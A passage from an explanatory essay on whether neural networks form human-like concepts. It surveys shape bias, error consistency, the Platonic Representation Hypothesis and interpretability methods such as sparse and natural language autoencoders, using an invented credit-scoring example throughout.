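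|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The older network depended most on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Better training, with the same architecture, cut its drop in performance from shuffling 36 image tiles by almost half. CLIP came very close to people.

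In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often could not identify the textures in the original pictures. They built a new test with separate, clearer pictures for shape and texture. ResNet-50's bias toward texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no bias. Two families of larger models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape. The new test measures how well a model can use each clue alone, not which one it follows when they conflict, so a network equally good with both could still label the elephant-skinned cat an elephant.

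Other recent work is consistent with CLIP's results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that a vision model shifts markedly from texture to shape when language guides its training, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. However, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which examines a decade of systems that describe pictures in words, concludes that recent multimodal models may still sometimes rely on different regions of a picture than people do.

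### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can lose the same share of their accuracy on quite different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of pictures that each gets right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on this share of pictures:

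c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c_obs be the share on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Suppose Ann, Ben and a network each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them should be both right or both wrong on about 68 of the pictures (c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68).

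| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Ann and the network | 65 | 5 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

All three have the same accuracy, but Ben finds the same pictures hard as Ann does, and the network mostly doesn't.

The real figures were similar. On the pictures that set shape against texture, agreement between errors (κ) averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system agreed no better with people, at 0.066, but agreed closely with ResNet-50, at 0.711. So networks can share many of their mistakes even though, as the metamers showed, they differ in what they ignore.

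In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such scores are. They reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted pictures, recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the data. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. A model trained the same way as CLIP came closest, but most differences between models next to each other in the ranking were too small to establish from the data.

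A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose a better network gets 95 of the 100 pictures right, and Ann also fails on all five that it misses. Then c_obs is 0.85, c_exp is 0.77 and κ is only 0.35, the highest value possible with those accuracies. A network can therefore look less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes. A high κ would not prove that two observers work alike either, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result.

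### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Unlike error consistency, which uses only the answers, feature visualisation tries to show what happens inside the network. A researcher picks a unit, starts with an image of random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation while the weights stay fixed. Without further constraints, the result is usually fine-grained noise that means nothing to people, much like an adversarial example.

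Researchers add constraints to make the picture legible. They may blur or shift the image between steps, or search only among pictures from a second network trained to produce realistic ones. Recognisable dogs and fences then appear, but partly because of the constraints, which come from people's expectations about pictures. Fabian Offert and Peter Bell use the term "perceptual bias" for the difference between how we expect a vision system to represent the world and how it actually does. They argue that the more legible a visualisation is, the less it shows of the network's own way of representing things.

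Two examples show that such visualisations can be useful but also misleading. A visualisation for the label "fence" contained people behind fences, as did some of the training photographs. A visualisation for "sunglasses" seemed to show desert landscapes reflected in the lenses. The training photographs did contain many reflected landscapes, but viewers had imagined the desert.

A legible picture can still be accurate as far as it goes, because it does activate the unit, but it may be a poor sample of everything that does. Suppose a lender illustrated the invented credit network's "risky" group with applicant A, who has used most of her credit. The example would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the group also contains B.

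### From photographs to loan files

A network can see differently from people and still have categories that translate into human concepts. "It relies on local shape" is a statement in human concepts, and someone who knows it can predict some of the network's mistakes. Non-robust features are a harder case. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on them, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that people can produce and manipulate such features without understanding them. The experiments do not test whether people could learn to understand these features, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves propose building human assumptions into training so that networks rely on them less.

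Results on everyday photographs may not even carry over to other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues found that the same type of network relied mostly on shape when trained on everyday photographs, more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images.

Tables of records are even further removed from these image experiments. The invisible change to the grey picture worked because 10,000 tiny steps added up. Changing A's credit use and recent applications by 1/255 each moves her score in the invented network by less than 0.02. A real credit model may have hundreds of columns, so small changes can add up to more, but each column has a name and a person can check it. A loan file also has nothing that corresponds to shape or texture.

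Error consistency could in principle compare a loan officer with a model, since it needs only their decisions and the right answers. The right answers are known for photographs, but a lender seldom finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

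## Whether networks come to share human categories

CLIP came much closer to human categories than older image networks did, and some researchers expect the remaining gap to close. They argue that people and networks have to deal with the same world, and that a system that deals with it well enough will divide it into roughly the same categories as people do. If they are right, there would be little left to translate into human concepts.

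### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different tasks, training data and kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the reality that casts them.

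Nobody can test this by matching two networks unit by unit, because they may have different numbers of units in a different order. But one can check whether both networks place the same inputs close together, meaning that those inputs produce similar internal states. Huh and colleagues mostly use a mutual nearest-neighbour measure. Let N_A(i) be the k items that network A places nearest to item i, and N_B(i) the k items that network B places nearest to it. With n items, the score is

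m = (1/n) · Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 5 and the item is a photograph of a robin. In one network, the five nearest pictures show a sparrow, a wren, a finch, a tomato and a postbox. In the other, they show a sparrow, a wren, a finch, a crow and an owl. The networks share three of the five, so the robin scores 0.6, and m is the average score over all the pictures. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and what order they come in. It can also compare a vision model with a language model, if one gets pictures and the other gets their captions.

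Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many new tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision models. Some evidence also involves people, as models that learn only from text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours.

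The match between the language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

Networks may converge on similar representations for three reasons. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that handles many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a large network from settling on a needlessly strange one. These reasons for networks to resemble one another don't obviously extend to people. A solution that is simple for a network with billions of weights may be far too complicated for human memory.

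Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. This world is a series of events, and a camera and a writer each record every event without losing anything. A network learns to tell pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to records a and b settles at

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant

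where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5. If they had nothing to do with each other, it would be 1. These probabilities are the same for the pictures and the sentences, because each event has exactly one of each, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

The proof does not hold when records lose information, as real ones do. Huh and colleagues note that language may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect a source with less information to match one with more only up to a limit, and found that more detailed captions improved the match.

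Two philosophical objections concern what the hypothesis means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations converge to, since a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to dogs and also to foxes in poor light, it may represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "dog or dimly lit fox" and always be right. Correlations can't settle which. The second objection matters little here, because machine categories don't depend on what activations represent.

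### What survives correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised a more practical challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

The problem is worst for measures that use all the similarities at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the complete table of similarities in one network with the complete table in another. For 1,024 pictures, each table covers over 500,000 pairs. If a layer has many units relative to the number of pictures, two unrelated tables will agree to some extent by chance, and this agreement increases with layer width. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match by luck.

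To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

s_corrected = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a corrected score of about 0.17, although the large model looks better aligned on raw scores.

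Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and call it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

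However, "neighbours" suggests a finer agreement than the experiments found. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of 1,024 assorted pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. With 15 million pictures to choose from, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores stayed stable for pairs of models that both took pictures or both took text. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of it, the score remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently.

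Later work disputes whether agreement is limited to neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then checked which links two models shared. This overlap also grew with the models' capability. But when they counted a shared link about 60% less for a 10% difference in length, the score fell to roughly a third of its original value and grew less with capability. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also argue that correcting for the selection of the best match among many layers can itself remove a real trend, and they consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question.

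The safest conclusion is that capable networks share broad groupings, such as birds or ships. Humans use these categories too, which makes translation more promising. But this is much weaker evidence about the finer distinctions that a particular decision might depend on.

### Comparisons with people

Psychologists often compare networks directly with people using an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In 2023, Martin Hebart and colleagues published 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 everyday objects, collected from more than 12,000 people.

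The choices can reveal what people were paying attention to. Researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative, one for each dimension they hope to discover. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers. The predicted probability that someone will pick c as the odd one out is

P(c) = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

A computer adjusts the numbers until they predict the choices well, while a penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero. The researchers interpret each dimension only afterwards, by looking at which objects score highest on it, and often find an obvious theme, such as animals or metal things.

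An invented case with two dimensions shows how people and a network might differ. The ambulance is white.

| | Person: vehicle | Person: red | Network: vehicle | Network: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ambulance | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For the person, the fire engine and the ambulance have a similarity of 4, the fire engine and the tomato 1, and the ambulance and the tomato 0. The formula gives a 94% chance that she rejects the tomato. For the network, the first two figures are swapped, so it has a 94% chance of rejecting the ambulance. The person and the network use the same two concepts but weight them differently.

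In a 2025 study, Florian Mahner and colleagues simulated odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG-16, an older image network, and recovered about 70 dimensions, almost as many as they recovered from people. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are or what they are for, while the network's mostly concerned visual properties. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to have a clear meaning, but comparing them directly with the human ones still showed substantial differences, so a label that fits the few pictures scoring highest on a dimension can be wrong for the rest.

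Changde Du and colleagues reported a closer match in the same year. They put 4.7 million odd-one-out questions to a language model and to a model that also accepts images. From the answers they derived 66 dimensions, which were mostly easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do. But these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it is not surprising that they can reproduce human judgements about familiar things. The dimensions also summarise only the models' answers, and the models may use quite different categories internally to produce them.

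Size alone doesn't seem to make networks judge similarity more as people do. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scale and architecture of vision models had almost no effect on their agreement with human similarity judgements, while the training data and the training task mattered much more. They also found that a simple reweighting of a network's internal numbers, fitted to human choices, improved agreement considerably, even on other sets of judgements. The networks therefore already represented much of what people attend to, but weighted it differently.

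In 2025 a team led by Muttenthaler tried to train the human emphasis into vision models. They adjusted one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate judgements about a large number of new pictures, and trained other vision models on those judgements. They then tested the models against fresh judgements from 473 people. On questions about broad categories, where guessing would give 33% agreement, the original models agreed with people roughly 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones roughly 66% to 69%. The retrained models also did better on several ordinary vision tasks, so human categories did not reduce performance in this case, though they had to be trained in deliberately.

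### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, has given a more theoretical reason to expect shared categories. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, he claims that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything about them that matters at a distance. He also claims that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, would learn roughly the same ones.

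A sealed container of gas illustrates the first claim. It holds an astronomical number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but anyone predicting the gas's effect on the rest of the room needs little more than its temperature and pressure. If X is the full state of the gas, Y is something far away from it, and S(X) is the summary, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

Temperature and pressure summarize the molecules well enough that further molecular detail doesn't help predict Y. Any system that has to predict Y with limited storage, whether a physicist or a network, therefore benefits from learning temperature and pressure.

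The argument is convincing for gases and probably for dogs and trees, whose effects reach many observers in many ways. It is weaker where a network can detect details that are lost at a distance. For example, the non-robust features of a photograph may have no effect on anything across the room, but the network receives the pixels themselves.

Credit files are a different sort of exception. Whether someone counts as having defaulted depends on a contract, and whether she can repay depends partly on what other lenders decide. The argument about gases doesn't imply that the resulting patterns have a short summary, or that people already have a word for that summary. Wentworth treats his hypothesis as something to test, and nobody has tested it for lending.

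### More capable systems

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the view that scale will close the gap between human and machine concepts. They grant that the overlap may have seemed to grow as models progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and code. But they argue that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that changing one meaningless word in a request can still drastically change a model's response. They also think systems that surpass people will probably widen the gap, since by definition we don't yet know how to do what such systems do.

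The last point needs more support than Hewitt and colleagues give it. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, using only arithmetic that a schoolchild could learn. A system can surpass people because it is faster or has more memory, and its categories may still be ordinary. It may also have found a pattern that nobody has noticed, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that surprised experts. Even then, people may be able to learn the pattern.

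The optimists' extrapolation also has a gap, because the number of categories a network shares with people can grow while the proportion falls. Suppose a network has 100 categories, 60 of which people also have, and its successor has 1,000, 300 of which people also have. The number of shared categories has grown fivefold, but the proportion has fallen from 60% to 30%. Both sides could cite this case as confirmation. Measurements of how well a model handles human tasks don't help decide between them, because they reflect only the shared categories and not the rest of the network's categories.

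### Learned and learnable concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between concepts that all systems learn and concepts that all systems could learn. The Platonic hypothesis and Wentworth's hypothesis are both about the concepts that systems do learn. Whether a network's categories can be translated depends on what people could learn, so they might all be translatable even if they differ greatly from ours.

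Two networks could also arrive independently at the same distinction when people have no adequate description of it, as Pierucci and colleagues note. Adversarial examples suggest that this already happens. A change designed to fool one network often fools others with a different architecture, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks having learned similar non-robust features. If they are right, these features are categories that networks share and people lack, at least for now.

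Agreement between networks is still useful evidence. If a second lender trains its own network, and it also refuses applicants A and B but approves the person halfway between them, the odd group is less likely to be an accident of the first network's weights. A description of the group would also work for both lenders. But the agreement doesn't provide that description. If describing the group took the same 166,751 inequalities for both networks, having the second network wouldn't help a loan officer. Lenders also can't count on such agreement, because Huh and colleagues apply their hypothesis only to systems that perform well on many tasks, and a credit model performs only one.

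Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism makes the claim about learnability explicit. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn if those algorithms generalise, meaning that they work on new cases because they have captured some structure in the data. The principle doesn't cover networks that have merely memorised their examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal computations, can succeed only if it is true. This gives researchers in the field a good reason to hope that it holds, but the evidence has to come from examining particular networks and trying to describe what is inside them.

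## Looking for human concepts inside a network

To describe what is inside a network, researchers have to turn its activations into something a person can read. In older methods, they start with a human concept and look for it in the network, while in newer ones they start with the activations and look for words that fit them.

### Checking units against a list

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017. It needs a trained image network and a collection of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The units it examines are filters that scan the whole picture, so each has an activation for every place in it. For one unit, the researcher marks the regions M where it is most active. For each concept on the list, she compares M with the outlined regions C:

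IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

This "intersection over union" is the area M and C share, divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Each unit gets the concept with the highest score as its label, provided that score is above 0.04.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives the example of a network that had learned to label scenes such as airfields and hangars. Some of its units matched the concept "airplane", although airplanes were not among the classes it had to predict. So a network may learn a human concept that nobody set out to teach it.

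Freiesleben finds the method's numbers much less impressive than the claims made for it. Even the best examples have an overlap of only about 30%, and the threshold of 0.04 is very low. Suppose an airplane covers 300 small squares of a picture. One unit is active on 200 squares, 20 of which are on the airplane, and scores 20/480, or 0.042. Another is active on 13 squares, all on the airplane, and scores 13/300, or 0.043. Both would pass as airplane detectors, but the first responds mostly to something else and the second may be a propeller detector.

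In ResNet, which Bau's team considered the most interpretable of their networks, only a small fraction of the units passed even this threshold. About three-quarters of the concepts on the list matched no unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37.

A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit in the way the label suggests. When the researchers removed units in a 2018 follow-up, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to how well ResNet detects airplanes. That is a guess, because if the units back one another up, ResNet could do without any one of them but not without all 37.

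### Testing a concept of one's own

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, lets the researcher choose the concept. It works like this:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a random set that do not.
2. Run them all through the network and record the internal state h(x) at one layer for each input x.
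3. Fit the straight boundary that best separates the two groups of internal states. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the examples.
4. Take the inputs that belong to some class k, such as zebras. For each one, calculate how fast the network's score for that class, s_k, would rise if the internal state moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇s_k(h(x)) · v

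5. Count how often the answer is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

A result near 1 means that adding a little of the concept nearly always raises the score for the class. Kim's team found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. An engineer can act on the second result, which the network's accuracy alone might never have revealed.

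The examples may have more in common than the researcher intended. Freiesleben describes a set of basketball pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange things, so the vector may stand for orange rather than basketballs. The choice of non-examples matters too, as the invented credit network shows. Suppose its lender wants to test the concept "quiet customer with an old account" and uses applicant B as the example. Her internal state is (0, 0.4), and the score is 2·h1 + h2.

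If the non-example is the applicant halfway between A and B, whose internal state is (0, 0), the concept vector points along h2 alone. Moving that way raises the score, so TCAV is 1. If the non-example is A, at (0.4, 0), the vector points towards h2 and equally away from h1. Because h1 has twice the weight of h2, moving that way lowers the score, so TCAV is 0. The lender would conclude from the first non-example that being a quiet customer always counts against an applicant, and from the second that it never does. A large random set of non-examples makes this reversal less likely, but the result still depends on where the non-examples come from.

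TCAV also detects only concepts that a straight boundary can separate, as Räz points out. And it can't search for non-human concepts, because nobody could supply the examples it needs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some units don't have a single meaning. One unit in an image network, for instance, seems to respond to cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across many units. Two units, for example, can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. The network can still distinguish the features if an input rarely involves more than one of them.

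A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small second network that takes an activation vector x, rewrites it as a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds x from that list:

encoder: f = max(0, W_e·x + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are above zero for any one input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the procedure learns these directions without using any human concepts.

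The largest autoencoder Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had about 34 million features. Nobody can label that many by hand, so a language model does it. It reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The label therefore depends only on what activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the output.

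In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of this kind in Llama 3.1, an open language model. Some worked well. One labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed "portafilter" and "ristretto". When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

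Other labels failed on new inputs. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active for the exposure of a photograph. Another, from a late layer, was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often labels fail. In both, a better label was easy to find: "the word exposure" and "words that begin with coff". Those are human concepts, so the features could be translated even though their original labels were wrong.

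*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists among the known failures features that never activate, duplicates, single concepts that split into several features, and features that change with the random starting point of the training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) measured the last of these by training autoencoders on the same layer of a Llama model with the same data, changing only the starting point. In one case, only 30% of the features were shared. A feature that disappears when someone repeats the training may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

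A feature with a good label may also have little effect on the network's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages with exact grammars, in which this was true of features that correlated with an interpretable property of the input. Such a feature is not a representation by the definition used here, because the network doesn't use it.

### Putting the activation into words

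Natural language autoencoders encode activations as text, so they need no separate labelling. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and generates a description a few paragraphs long. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, uses only that description to produce a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

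The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many inputs:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so reconstructing from the descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar score of 0.7 for a version trained separately on Qwen, an open model. On other measures, a reconstruction can score well just because the reconstructor has learned what activations at that layer are generally like. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* therefore also uses shuffled descriptions as a baseline, since only a description that beats them carries information about the particular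 input text.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

But the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The team advises reading the descriptions for themes.

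The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When they added enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were very odd. Still, the description had identified something the model was using to plan its rhyme.

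### What a model is in a position to say

The Jacobian lens asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at that position and every later one, and average the result over a thousand texts:

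J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

They then pass an activation through this average and through the model's usual last step, a table W_U that turns the final internal state into a score for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h) )

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The average separates what the model could produce in many contexts from what it is about to produce in this one.

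When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with the rugby component and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

Each token has its own direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for everything that can be built by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. They also split the model's representations of single concepts, such as a sport or a country, into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with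 5% for swapping the part outside.

More than nine-tenths of the model's representation of something as ordinary as soccer therefore lies outside J-space, so a pattern outside J-space can still correspond to a human concept. In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage set in the past. It used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, the model again handled the tense correctly, and this time "past" appeared while it was reading the passage.

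In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### What the unexplained part means

The natural language autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, leaving up to 35% unexplained. These figures don't necessarily show how much of a network lies beyond human concepts.

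But variance measures how much the numbers change, which can differ from how much they affect the output. Suppose h1 varies a great deal among a lender's applicants and h2 hardly varies. A description that captured h1 perfectly and left out h2 might explain 95% of the variance in the invented network's hidden layer, but it would not explain why the network refused B, whose whole score comes from h2. The J-space result shows the same thing in a real model, where 6% or 7% of the variance had most of the influence on the model's output.

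We also don't know what the unexplained part consists of. It may include noise that the network ignores, ordinary information that didn't fit into a few paragraphs or that the verbaliser wasn't good enough to express, and categories that nobody can put into words. The reconstruction error combines all of these, so a better autoencoder could reduce the error without anyone learning a new concept.

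The explained part needs similar caution, because a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation very well from features that nobody can label. Its error measures only how well the features rebuild the vector. A natural language autoencoder is a better test because its reconstruction has to pass through text. Even so, an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a network's categories have a translation. The standard used here requires that a person be able to apply the description to new cases, but the tests of these autoencoders measured how well another model could reconstruct the activation and how well a grader could recover facts about the text.

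### Finding what one looks for

Pierucci and colleagues object more generally that researchers have mostly used instruments designed to detect human concepts, so the results are not a fair sample of what is inside a network. They use this to explain why researchers keep finding things people already have words for, such as refusal, sentiment and truth, even though a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They compare the puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no sign of aliens.

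Räz makes a related point about Network Dissection, borrowing the "bad lot" argument of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The best explanation from a limited set may be false, because the true one may not be in the set. Likewise, if the right concept isn't on Network Dissection's list, the method will return the closest one that is. Letting people look at the pictures doesn't fully solve this, since the same region fits many descriptions. For example, Räz suggests that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

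The objection is hard to answer for Network Dissection and TCAV, because people supply the concepts in both. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't begin with a concept, so they can find things nobody was looking for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, and before the message contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language, and when they looked, they found such data.

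That case answers only part of the objection, because it revealed something unexpected but entirely human. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers usually judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. Natural language autoencoders are designed to favour human concepts. The verbaliser first learns from ordinary summaries of texts, and a penalty during training keeps it close to readable language. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The two networks were passing on more information in a form people could not read, and the designers reasonably prevented this.

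Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Text contains many patterns that people can name, and some of them can still be detected after a random network has processed the text. A high score for a label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the category in training.

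Interventions are a better safeguard. If researchers change a pattern of activations and the output changes in a specific, repeatable way, the pattern matters to the computation, whatever its label. Interventions can also expose a bad label, as when suppressing the supposed coffee feature removed a coffin. But intervening on a pattern that nobody can describe only identifies the pattern without explaining what it represents. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, suggests applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting what they agree on. This should help to confirm human concepts, but it won't help with the network's other categories if all the methods favour human concepts.

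Despite this objection, the rabbit and the rugby swap are good evidence that language models use some human concepts, regardless of how researchers found them. But these findings don't show what proportion of a network's categories are human concepts.

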